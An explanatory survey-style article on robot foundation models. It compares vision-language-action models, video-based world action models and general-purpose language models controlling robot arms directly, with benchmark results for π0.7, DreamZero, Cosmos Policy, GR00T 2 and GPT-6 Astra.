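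Black and colleagues also borrowed from language models in how they trained π0. They pretrained it on demonstrations of mixed quality from many robots, then trained it further on carefully chosen recordings of particular tasks. A robot can learn to work smoothly from the carefully chosen recordings, but they contain too few mistakes for it to learn how to recover from one. The pretraining demonstrations contain many fumbled grasps and corrections, and learning from these addresses the compounding of errors in behavioural cloning.

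### Other ways to divide the model

Most developers now use some version of this design, with a smaller backbone than RT-2's. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists backbones of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, most of them between 2 and 4 billion. An action head turns the backbone's features into movements, using flow matching, diffusion (a closely related way of turning noise into an action) or tokens.

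GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots that the chip maker NVIDIA released in 2025, has a similar design to π0. A pretrained vision-language model interprets the scene, and a newly trained diffusion head produces the movement. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, from the same year, also has two parts, but they run on separate computers. A backbone derived from the company's Gemini model runs in the cloud, and a smaller decoder on the robot turns its output into actions. This lets the robot use a larger backbone than it could carry, but the robot needs a network connection and has to keep moving smoothly while it waits for the backbone's output.

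### Protecting what the backbone knows

An untrained action expert attached to a trained backbone starts with random weights, so its first predictions are meaningless. Training sends gradients, which specify how each weight should change, back through the network, and the action expert's gradients push the backbone to adapt to those predictions. Driess and colleagues found that this slowed training and made the robot worse at following instructions. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot running π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picks up a piece of trash instead.

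If training on actions damages the backbone's understanding of words, the robot loses some of the inherited knowledge that was the main reason for using a vision-language model.

An obvious remedy is to freeze the backbone and train only the action expert. Driess and colleagues tried this, and the robot succeeded 0 per cent of the time. They concluded that vision-language models, which have seen no robot data, don't represent enough of the details of a scene that control requires. That is evidence against the simplest version of the case for VLAs, because adding an action expert isn't enough and the backbone has to learn something about robots too.

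Their own remedy, which they call knowledge insulation, trains both parts at the same time but on different signals. The backbone learns to predict actions as FAST tokens, along with ordinary questions about images. The action expert learns to produce the same actions by flow matching. It can use everything that the backbone computes, but its gradients stop at the boundary and never reach the backbone's weights. The total training error is

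*L* = *L*(tokens) + α*L*(flow)

where α sets the weight of the second term. The first term changes the backbone, and the second changes only the action expert.

The tokens serve only to train the backbone. When the robot is running, the policy uses the action expert instead, so it keeps π0's speed. With this method, the robot in the spoon example picked up the spoon, and the model trained much faster than π0. The older model that used FAST tokens alone also got the spoon into the bin, but very slowly.

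### Unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence had used an earlier form of the method in π0.5, released in April 2025. The model's backbone first learned from tokens alone. The team added the action expert in a second stage, when they trained the model on data from wheeled robots. According to the company, a robot running π0.5 could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in.

The model also works with two levels of instruction. Alongside an overall request such as "clean the kitchen", the policy receives a line of text naming the next step, such as "open the fridge door". The overall request is the same in every home, but the right next step depends on what is lying around, and vision-language models are good at working that out from an image. The text serves much the same purpose as the short commands in Hi Robot.

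π0.5's results on LIBERO-PRO suggest that understanding instructions remained a weak point. A policy can score well on familiar tasks by learning what people usually do in a scene, so training does little to make it use the instructions.

### Steering π0.7

Physical Intelligence addressed this problem again in π0.7, released in April 2026. The model has about 5 billion parameters, including a backbone built on Google's Gemma 3 and an action expert with 860 million. It can also use several seconds of past camera images to track what it has already done.

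The main change in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) is in the prompt. The team wanted to train on much more varied data, including clumsy demonstrations, failures and recordings of earlier models at work. Ordinary imitation learning handles such a mixture badly because the policy copies the bad attempts along with the good ones, so the team labeled each recording with how it had gone. A label might give a length of 8,000 steps and a quality of 5 out of 5, and indicate whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment.

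When the robot is running, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a length as short as the fastest 15 per cent of recordings of that task. The policy was also trained on recordings of poor work, but the labels in the prompt indicate that it should not imitate them. The software can also strengthen the labels' effect by computing the movement with and without them, then shifting the result further in the direction the labels changed it.

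Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the top 30, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. Models trained with labels kept improving as they added lower-ranked demonstrations, while the same additions could make models trained without labels worse.

Labels and text still leave out details such as how to grip a handle, so the prompt can also include pictures of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters, pretrained on web images and video, produces these pictures from the current view and the next step. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors, and the robot keeps using the previous pictures meanwhile. The policy takes 38 to 127 milliseconds per prediction on one such processor.

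The pictures helped most when an instruction went against the usual pattern. In the training data, robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse, and π0.7 could do the reverse only with the generated pictures. In another test, the robot was told to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Earlier models had trouble with this, and π0.7 did much better. The microwave result is only partial evidence in favour of vision-language models, though, because it also depended on a generator that had learned from images and video how scenes change.

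On difficult tasks from its training data, such as making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, the single π0.7 model matched specialist versions of an earlier model. The company had tuned each specialist for one task by reinforcement learning. π0.7 folded laundry and built boxes faster than the specialists did. However, it had learned partly from recordings of those specialists, so they had to be trained first. A version of π0.7 trained without recordings of earlier models did worse on every task.

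### Recombining skills

The most ambitious claim for π0.7 is that it can combine familiar skills to do something new, as a language model can translate a sentence and format the result as code without having been trained on that combination. Ai and colleagues tested this on unfamiliar pairings of robots and tasks, and on appliance tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations.

In one test, the policy had to fold a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. All the company's folding data came from other robots, mostly a smaller, lighter pair of arms. The policy succeeded in 80 per cent of its attempts. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6 per cent. On average, the operators completed slightly more of the task, 90.9 per cent against the policy's 85.6.

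The operators had three attempts each and no time to practise, so the policy was compared with an expert's first tries. An afternoon's practice would probably have improved their results. The policy's result is still impressive, because copying the original movements wouldn't have worked well. People steering the small arms tended to tilt the gripper as it approached the cloth, while π0.7 brought the larger arms straight down, which suited their position over the table. If this kind of transfer proves reliable, companies could record demonstrations on cheap arms that are easy to steer and use the recordings for industrial arms that are harder to steer.

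Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) also describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot made a few false starts and finished only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then used the instructions from several coached attempts to train a second model that issues them automatically. Over five tasks taught this way, without anyone steering an arm by remote control, the robot did roughly as well alone as it had with a coach.

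It is hard to say how new the air fryer was to the robot. After a long search through the training data, the company found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some related material in a public dataset. The backbone had presumably also learned about air fryers from the web. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that in such a large dataset they can't always tell which tasks are new. They also acknowledge that the model may be remixing pieces of other tasks, but argue that this was their goal.

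A further test suggests that variety in the data matters for this ability. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. The new tasks included wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan.

Robots are still less reliable at new tasks than at familiar ones. Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data, but between 60 and 80 per cent for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

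Customers can close some of that gap with their own data. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models as an online service. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload recordings from their own robots, the company fine-tunes a model on them, and the robots query that model over the internet. The company says its pretrained models greatly reduce how much data each customer needs, but customers still have to start by recording some.

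## The view that robots need pretraining on physical data and video

A VLA's backbone has learned mostly from text and still images. It can locate a plate in an image, but little in its training shows how the plate moves when a gripper closes on the rim. Some researchers consider this the main weakness of VLAs. They want to pretrain robots on physical data instead, but disagree about whether to use recordings of people handling objects or ordinary video.

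### What text leaves out

Generalist, a robotics company whose team includes co-inventors of the VLA, calls the missing knowledge "physical commonsense". Someone taking a book from a tightly packed shelf may nudge it sideways to make room for a finger, or slide it to the edge before lifting it. People hardly notice these movements, let alone write them down. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, because people acquire it through practice and find it hard to put into words.

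The company accepts that models trained on the internet learn a different kind of common sense and can write plans and code for robots. In its view, they lack the experience of acting, feeling the result and correcting the movement. "Internet data has no proprioception, no intervention, no consequence," it writes. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. The company compares such a model to someone who has studied the driving manual but never driven.

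NVIDIA's robotics researchers emphasize change over time more than touch. Their *Beyond VLAs* argues that a vision-language model learns to produce text about images, so it doesn't learn how a towel folds or where an object lands when the gripper lets go. As an example, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that a VLA told to untie a shoelace will fail if its robot data doesn't include that movement, however much it has learned about shoelaces.

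Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a similar argument about AI in general. He thinks a system that mainly predicts text won't come to understand the physical world, and that machines should learn by predicting what happens in it.

RT-2's results support the complaint, since the model learned no new movements from the web. This shows a limit of pretraining on text, but it remains to be shown that another kind of pretraining would teach robots new movements.

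### Pretraining on recorded manipulation

Generalist collects physical data by recording people's hands at work. It objects to teleoperation because the delay and weak sense of touch make operators slow and deliberate, and a robot that imitates them becomes slow and jerky. Speeding up the recordings doesn't solve the problem, because a dropped object still falls at its normal speed. The company instead gives people light handheld devices that let them feel the forces involved. It says that after a few minutes, users stop planning each movement and start reacting. They have used the devices to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures.

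By 2026 the company had more than half a million hours of such data, or about 57 years of continuous recording. That is still a tiny fraction of the 100,000 years Goldberg gives for a large vision-language model.

Generalist (2026) trained about 99 per cent of the parameters of its GEN-1 model from scratch on this data. It describes pretraining on vision-language data or video as a "crutch" for a field that was short of robot data. Generalist declines to call GEN-1 a VLA or a world model, because the company borrowed ideas from both and cares more about how little robot data a new task needs.

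Generalist's *GEN-1 / Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery* reports success rates above 99 per cent on several simple tasks, each with about an hour of robot data. According to The Robot Report, none of the pretraining data came from robots, so the model had to learn both to use the robot's body and to do the task from that same hour of data. Generalist says a later version, GEN-1.5, can pick up a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration placed in its input.

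These results are good evidence that a model can learn to move from recorded manipulation, but weaker evidence against language pretraining. The company hasn't compared GEN-1 with a model that learned from the same half-million hours but started from a vision-language model. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether starting from a vision-language model still helps.

### How a world action model works

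Few laboratories have half a million hours of recorded manipulation, but video is easy to download. A world action model (WAM) starts from a video generator, a network trained on web video to generate a clip from a first image and a written description. Further training on robot data teaches it to predict the robot's actions along with future frames.

Let *o* be the present view, *l* the instruction, *o*′ the next second or two of video and *a* the chunk of actions that goes with it. A VLA learns *p*(*a* | *o*, *l*), the probability of the actions alone. A WAM learns the joint probability of the video and the actions, which splits into two factors:

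*p*(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *l*) = *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *l*) × *p*(*a* | *o*, *o*′)

The first factor is video prediction. Given a kitchen and the instruction "put the plate on the stove", it covers what the camera should show as the robot does the job. The second is inverse dynamics, which works backwards from a change to the actions that caused it. If the gripper is two centimetres further left in the next frame, the command was probably "two centimetres left". (The full version also includes earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints.)

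This split is appealing because the two factors can be learned from different data. The first doesn't involve motor commands, so a model can learn much of it from videos of people or other robots. The second needs recordings from the robot itself, but they needn't show the task being learned, because a command that moves the gripper left does so whether the robot is cooking or tidying. In The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Jim Fan of NVIDIA describes the two stages as separating "how the world looks and behaves" from "how this particular robot actuates."

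Some systems generate a video with one network, then use a second, called an inverse-dynamics model, to recover the actions from it. Others train a single network to produce the video and the actions together, in the hope that the movements will match the video more closely.

Neither arrangement fully resolves Generalist's complaint, because a light grip and a crushing one can look the same on camera, and inverse dynamics can't recover a force that has no visible effect. Ye and colleagues expect that future WAMs may predict touch and force as well as images.

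### DreamZero

DreamZero, which Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, is a single network of this kind. It has 14 billion parameters and starts from Wan2.1, an open video generator. The researchers added only small components to read joint positions and handle actions.

Training uses flow matching, as in π0, but on video and actions together. The software adds the same proportion of noise to both. When the robot is running, the network turns noise into 1.6 seconds of video and the matching actions. Once the robot has moved, the software replaces the predicted frames with the frames its cameras recorded. Errors in one chunk of video therefore don't feed into the next, as they would if the model were generating a long video.

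The team collected about 500 hours of teleoperation with a mobile two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They avoided repeating tasks, and recordings averaged 4.4 minutes and about 42 small tasks. For tests on a single arm, they used DROID, a varied public dataset. For comparison, they trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on the same data. Unlike DreamZero, both VLAs had already learned from thousands of hours of other robot data.

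All the tests on the two-armed robot took place in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. The table gives averages in per cent. "Progress" includes credit for partly finished tasks.

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, familiar tasks, progress | 62.2 | 27.4 |
| Two arms, new tasks, progress | 39.5 | 16.3 |
| One arm, new tasks, progress | 49 | 33 |
| One arm, new tasks, fully completed | 22.5 | 12.5 |

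The new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some credit for progress. DreamZero had a large lead but was far from reliable. As the last row shows, it completed the task in nine of 40 trials (22.5 per cent), against five for the better VLA.

VLAs that started from a vision-language model alone, with no earlier robot data, scored close to zero. In a shorter training run, a VLA with 14 billion parameters, as many as DreamZero, still made no progress on easy picking and placing, where DreamZero scored 50 per cent. Ye and colleagues conclude that VLAs have trouble learning from varied data. A score of zero may also mean that 500 hours of data was too little for a VLA, or that the training method didn't suit it. Varied data helped π0.7, which is also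 a VLA, a great deal, though it had far more data to learn from.

DreamZero's advantage shrank when every model received 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of a single task. It did about as well as the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables, and better at packing fruit. Predicting video therefore seems most useful when a robot has few examples of the task.

The researchers also tested the claim that a WAM can learn from video without motor commands. They filmed 12 minutes of people doing nine of the new tasks and trained DreamZero to predict those frames alongside its usual data. Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. Twenty minutes of video from another robot raised it to 55.4 per cent. With standard errors of 8 to 10 points on each figure, the gains could be due to chance. In a separate test, the model adapted to that other robot with 30 minutes of recordings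 and could still follow instructions about objects that were not in them, such as a teddy bear.

### The cost of generating frames

On one processor, the first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to compute each 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would have spent most of its time standing still.

The team let the robot carry out one chunk while the computer worked on the next, and divided the computation between two processors. They also cut the number of steps from noise to finished output from 16 to 4 by reusing the network's last prediction whenever its predictions were barely changing. A single step would be faster, but the frames would remain mostly noise, and in ordinary training the network rarely has to predict clean actions from noisy frames. So they added a last round of training in which the frames are much noisier than the actions. On the table-clearing task, average progress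 was 83 per cent with four steps. With one step, it was 52 per cent without the extra training and 74 per cent with it.

The final version takes about 150 milliseconds per chunk, or roughly seven chunks a second, on two of NVIDIA's data-centre processors. Ye and colleagues note that VLAs can produce more than 20 a second on consumer graphics cards. The one-step result suggests that the robot doesn't need a finished picture of the future to act. Much of the benefit may come from learning to predict video, and if so, later models could skip some of the computation.

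### Cosmos Policy

*Cosmos Policy* (January 2026), a smaller NVIDIA model, partly takes that approach. It starts from Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator with 2 billion parameters, and leaves its architecture unchanged. The generator works on a sequence of compressed frames, so the researchers represent all the other data as frames too. They rescale the numbers in an action chunk to lie between −1 and 1, and fill a blank frame with copies of them. The joint positions have a separate frame, as does the "value", an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed from the predicted state.

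For a robot with three cameras, the sequence contains, in order, the present joint positions and images, the actions, the future positions and images, and the value. The model predicts future positions and images only for the end of the chunk of actions, whereas DreamZero predicts the video in between. If the robot needs only its next movement, the software can discard the predicted positions and images.

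The model succeeded in 98.5 per cent of LIBERO trials, compared with 96.9 per cent for π0.5. On 24 RoboCasa tasks, it scored 67.1 per cent when trained on 50 demonstrations per task, slightly better than policies trained on 300. In 101 trials with a real two-armed robot, it averaged 93.6 per cent over four tasks.

Two of those tasks were hard for the VLAs. When candies lay scattered on the table, a version of OpenVLA-OFT often reached between two of them, an averaging error that flow matching avoids. π0.5 had trouble with the slider on a plastic bag, where the tolerance is about a millimetre. Neither problem is clear evidence against vision-language pretraining, though. OpenVLA-OFT's error probably comes from how it predicts actions, and a different action head could fix it.

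*Cosmos Policy* also tests video pretraining more directly, by training the same network from random weights. Without pretraining, its average success rate in simulation fell by only 3.9 points. On a real shirt-folding task with just 15 demonstrations, its score fell by 18.7 points, to 80.8, and its movements became so jerky that the team stopped testing for fear of damaging the robot. When the researchers kept the pretrained weights but did not train the model to predict future images and values, its success rate in simulation fell by 1.5 points. Pretraining on video clearly helped, but the simulated tests are a poor measure of how much.

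### GR00T 2

NVIDIA had already previewed GR00T N2, a WAM based on DreamZero, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*. On 9 November 2026, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, which builds on its Cosmos video models and uses one diffusion network to predict frames and actions together.

The main change is the amount of data. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. Across 72 tasks on real robots, average progress rose from 50 to 70 per cent as NVIDIA increased the amount of human video. The mixture also makes the two versions of this view harder to tell apart, since it includes handheld recordings of the kind that Generalist recommends.

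NVIDIA tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. Docca (2026), in a company post, *Practice Makes Precise*, says the model completed 40 of them at least once without any demonstrations of the task, but 易 puts its average success rate at 40 per cent. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71 per cent, and five raised it to 95 per cent. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record, whereas GEN-1 needed an hour of robot data, although the two companies used different tasks.

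GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations by people or other robots. In a chemistry test, a robot lined a funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65 per cent of attempts, although only people had demonstrated the job. A robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60 per cent of attempts after training on demonstrations with a handheld gripper. In both cases the model still needed some general movement data from the robot, as one would expect from the argument from inverse dynamics.

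A faster version takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of the human video and planned to release the weights in December 2026, so other laboratories should be able to check these results on their own robots.

### Searching for actions with V-JEPA 2

Video contains many details that a robot doesn't need to predict, such as the exact reflections on a plate. In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which can ignore such details because it predicts features instead of pixels. Features are lists of numbers that a network computes from an image, and training can teach the network to leave out unpredictable details.

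V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, applies the idea to robots. It learns forward dynamics, the reverse of what an inverse-dynamics model learns, so it predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action. It isn't yet a policy because it doesn't choose an action, so the robot has to search through possible actions to find one to take.

Suppose *g* is a picture of the goal, with the plate on the stove. Let *E* be the network that turns an image into features, and *F* the one that predicts how an action changes them. The software tries many candidate actions and picks the one that makes

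‖*F*(*E*(*o*), *a*) − *E*(*g*)‖

as small as possible, so that the predicted outcome lies as near as possible to the goal. If moving left brings the predicted features closer to those of the goal picture than moving right does, the robot moves left, and the search begins again from the new view.

Ye and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 could plan manipulation tasks it had no training for after learning from 62 hours of robot data, an eighth of what DreamZero used on its two-armed robot. They object that searching for actions takes time, and doubt that a system that does this could match DreamZero's seven predictions a second. However, a system that searches can reject an action whose predicted outcome is bad, whereas DreamZero carries out the one it generates.

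*Cosmos Policy* tried to get some of both. In its planning mode, the policy proposes several action chunks, and a second copy of the model predicts the outcome and value of each. To reduce the effect of errors, it makes three outcome predictions per chunk and five value estimates per outcome, and the robot carries out the chunk with the best combined score. This raised the average score on the two hardest tasks by 12.5 points. But choosing each two-second chunk took about five seconds, which is too slow to react to something like a slipping plate.

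### Plausible videos that are wrong

Most of DreamZero's failures came from the video it generated rather than from its actions. The robot followed frames that showed the wrong thing. A smaller version with 5 billion parameters was more prone to this, and made 21 per cent progress on easy tasks, compared with 50 per cent for the larger version.

Ye and colleagues find this encouraging, because any improvement in video generators should then improve robots. They may be too optimistic, because developers train video generators largely to produce footage that looks right. A video of a finger meeting a handle one centimetre too high looks almost right, but a gripper with the same error may miss the handle. DreamZero is weak at tasks that need accuracy below a centimetre, such as inserting a key, though its developers point to Cosmos Policy's success with the plastic bag as a sign that WAMs can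 be precise.

Training data can also make the predictions too optimistic. The first version of Cosmos Policy learned only from demonstrations, which nearly always succeed, and it could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the slider. Its predictions became more accurate after the team trained it on 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks, including failures. Web video can't easily replace these recordings because it contains few examples of robots dropping objects.

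### The language that remains

These models still rely on text for instructions, even if it is a poor guide to movement. DreamZero processes its instructions with a text encoder, a pretrained network that turns words into numbers, and its developers kept that encoder's weights fixed. Cosmos Policy uses T5-XXL, a language model trained on web text. The video generators also learned from clips paired with written descriptions, which is how they connect "untie the shoelace" with the right pictures.

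Long tasks may need even more language. DreamZero's visual memory covers six to seven seconds, and Ye and colleagues suggest either extending it or adding a separate planner. NVIDIA used a reasoning model as the planner for toy assembly. It planned the steps and checked the results, while GR00T 2 moved the arms and recovered from mistakes. 易 reports that the combination succeeded 97 or 98 times in 100 attempts at each of three toys.

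## The view that a general-purpose model can control the robot directly

The approaches covered so far all rely on a controller built or trained for robots. In September 2026, Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that general-purpose models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may soon control robots without one.

His argument is mostly about how quickly robot abilities could spread. Today a robot usually runs its own model that engineers have fitted to that type of machine, so every new use takes deliberate work. A general-purpose model runs in the cloud and isn't tuned to any one body. The robot only has to send it sensor data and accept its commands, which may take no more than a software update. The same model could then operate a factory arm or a car, and each improvement to the model would reach every connected robot without new sensors or processors.

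Isola says such robots still perform much worse than purpose-built ones. He also warns that models respond slowly and may be too unreliable for dangerous work, and that hackers may get in through the connection a model uses to steer a robot.

### One turn of the loop

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "LLM as policy" and defines it by two rules: no learned policy may stand between the language model and the robot, and the language model may not be fine-tuned on robots or on the task. SayCan breaks the first rule because its skills are learned, and so does ScaleVLA, which trains an action head on a frozen large model. A model can satisfy both rules even if its original training data included some robot recordings.

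Zhang and colleagues tested models on the simulated two-armed robot from the RoboDojo benchmark. If the task were to put a plate on a stove, one turn would go like this (the coordinates are invented):

1. The software sends the model images from three cameras and 14 numbers that describe the hands, the usual seven for each. The model also receives the joint angles and the text of all earlier turns.
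2. The model names the numbers it wants to change, such as a right-hand position of (0.20, −0.35, 0.82) metres, and adds a note explaining the move. It has to estimate the position from the images, because it receives no depth readings or object coordinates.
3. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target and works out the joint angles. If *f*(*q*) is the pose of the hand when the joints have angles *q*, the software looks for a *q* that makes *f*(*q*) equal to the target. This is geometry and involves no learning. The software then plans a path and sends the arm 25 commands a second.
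4. When the arm stops, the software sends new images and the distance by which the hand missed its target, and the next turn begins.

The attempt ends when the simulator detects success, the model gives up, or the model reaches either 100 turns or the benchmark's limit on robot steps. The simulation pauses while the model generates its answer.

### Early results with Claude

When Berman and colleagues tested this kind of control in July 2026, it barely worked. Several language models sent seven-number commands to the simulated arm in the LIBERO benchmark and received images and force readings after each movement. They succeeded in 0 to 5.5 per cent of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best. Newer models did get further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the object and grasp it.

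The models struggled partly because they had trouble judging positions. The team gave them a cursor that they could move over the gripper camera's image to read the distance to any point. On a set of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6 to 32 per cent.

Pretrained controllers helped much more. The team let the language models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA, by accepting, editing or replacing each movement it proposed. Every model did far better this way than alone, but on the standard tasks every combination did worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, Mythos Preview succeeded in a fair proportion of trials.

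Legged robots showed the same pattern. Models could steer a four-legged robot through simple navigation tasks when they had a pretrained walking controller, but no model could get a simulated humanoid up from the floor without one.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Zhang and colleagues ran it 50 times on each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. It averaged 22.48 per cent, compared with 19.34 per cent for DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 0.88 per cent with the same tools, so the tools can't explain Astra's result.

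The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column shows the result for the best trained policy on each type of task, which is not always the same policy.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (unfamiliar instructions) | 31.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
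| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |

Astra did well when the hard part was working out what to do, but badly when it was the movement. It completed an equation with the right symbol in 40 per cent of trials, which no trained policy managed even once. In a mahjong task, it could pick out the matching tile but never finished, while one trained policy succeeded 90 per cent of the time. When building a tower, it knocked over the blocks already in place as it reached for the next one.

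Astra's lead depends on the open tasks. RoboDojo supplies no demonstrations of them for the trained policies to learn from. On the average of the other four task types, DM0.5 leads Astra by 23.7 per cent to 20.4. Whether the open tasks should count is debatable, because a general-purpose model is supposed to be able to do unfamiliar jobs without demonstrations.

The models also received different information. Each prompt to a language model included a "recipe" from the benchmark's wiki, which described the task and the stages that earn partial credit. Nobody reran the trained policies with this text. But those policies had learned from the benchmark's demonstrations, while Astra had none in the main test.

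Astra can correct some of its own mistakes during an attempt. Zhang and colleagues interfered with the robot in eight arrangements of a picking-up task that Astra normally solved. When they turned every camera image upside down, it still succeeded in all eight. When they reversed the coordinate axes, it succeeded in four. They did not tell Astra about the reversal, though the limits listed for the tool offered a clue. In one of those trials, Astra wrote that it had judged forward and back the wrong way round, and it then moved the arm the other way. When they added random errors averaging ten centimetres to every movement, it succeeded in three.

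### Why another study reports 81.9 per cent

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which covers 12 benchmarks, gives the same model 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo. Its authors changed two conditions.

Astra received the demonstrations that trained policies learn from. Before the test, the model went through the recordings for each task and assembled a package of notes, example movements, pictures and short Python programs. The package then stayed fixed, and every attempt started with it. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its input while its weights stay the same.

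They also let each attempt run for up to ten times the usual number of robot steps, which accounts for most of the difference. The extended limit roughly tripled success, so with demonstrations and the standard limit it was about 27 per cent. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same result, 26.92 per cent, also with demonstrations.

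The 81.9 per cent therefore measures what Astra can eventually finish when speed doesn't matter. Attempts under the extended limit took more than three hours on average. The comparison figures come from the standard limit, so the size of Astra's lead means little. Extra steps also can't undo every mistake. In one trial, Astra tipped over a cup, set it upright and carried on pouring, but the liquid had already spilled onto the table.

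Demonstrations don't always help. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one demonstration of the same task with the objects arranged differently. Its success rate fell from 22.9 to 17.9 per cent when the demonstration consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9 per cent when it was a written description. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that no longer fitted the scene, or that it already understood the task and lacked only precision.

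Zhou and colleagues got the opposite result on five tasks from LIBERO-Plus, another modified version of LIBERO. Written steps raised success from 64 to 78 per cent, and combining them with video frames and recorded movements raised it to 86. Showing only the first and last frames lowered it to 46. The form of the demonstration matters, but the two studies also used different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement.

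### Keeping the whole attempt in view

Zhang and colleagues kept only the images from the last two turns in Astra's input. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, kept images from the entire attempt. If *l* is the instruction, *V* an opening video, *F*ᵢ the frames that arrive at turn *i* and *y*ᵢ the model's answer, the next action comes from

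*a*ᵢ ~ π(· | *l*, *V*, *F*₁, *y*₁, *F*₂, *y*₂, …, *F*ᵢ)

The test used RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that a robot can't do from the current image alone. The robot may have to count its own movements, keep track of an object that has been hidden and moved, or repeat a motion from a video.

Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 trials, or 92.1 per cent. The highest-scoring trained policy on the leaderboard reached 60.8 per cent. Another team's system, in which Astra planned and a VLA trained on RoboMME moved the arm, reached 79.1 per cent. People scored 90.5 per cent on the same tasks, but their job was easier because they chose skills from a list and a planner with perfect information about the scene carried them out. Jedlicki and colleagues refined their set-up on the test trials, which may have helped Astra somewhat.

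Two tasks accounted for 46 of the 63 failures. In one, Astra pushed a cube onto a target and declared the task finished without opening the gripper, which the benchmark requires. In the other, it had to press a button at the moment a moving cube reached a target. It sometimes pressed the button by accident while lowering the hand into position, and sometimes pressed it too late.

### Sharing control with a trained policy

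Astra did better on RoboMME without a trained policy than the other team's system did with one, but this isn't a general rule. The robotics company Galbot paired Astra with the VLA π0.5 in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026). π0.5 proposes a run of 50 movements, and Astra either lets the robot carry out up to 15 of them or replaces them with up to five of its own. The table gives success rates in per cent.

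| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 16 | 26 | 48 |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 36 | 98 | 92 |
| RoboCasa365, tasks in π0.5's training | 32 | 22 | 40 |
| RoboCasa365, new combinations of skills | 4 | 56 | 36 |

The trained policy helped when it had already learned the movements a task needed. On RoboDojo, where π0.5 had trained on the tasks, it supplied 86 per cent of the movements while Astra corrected the target or the grip. RoboLab provides no training data, and most of its tasks are simple picking and placing, which Astra could do alone. Each figure comes from only 25 or 50 trials, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The team also chose mainly RoboDojo tasks at which π0.5 did poorly, which left more room for improvement.

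Performance also depends on how the two models work together. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares several arrangements on RoboDojo. When Astra only set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out unsupervised, the success rate was 5.8 per cent, slightly below the 6.9 per cent π0.5 achieved on its own. The rate rose to 25.8 per cent when Astra reviewed the proposed movements four at a time, and to 54.2 per cent when demonstrations were added. A system of this kind scored 49.17 per cent on the official leaderboard, more than twice Astra's score alone. These results are evidence against strictly dividing planning from movement, since most of the benefit came from letting Astra intervene in the movements. In July, however, the same kind of supervision had made MolmoAct perform worse.

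### Touch and accuracy

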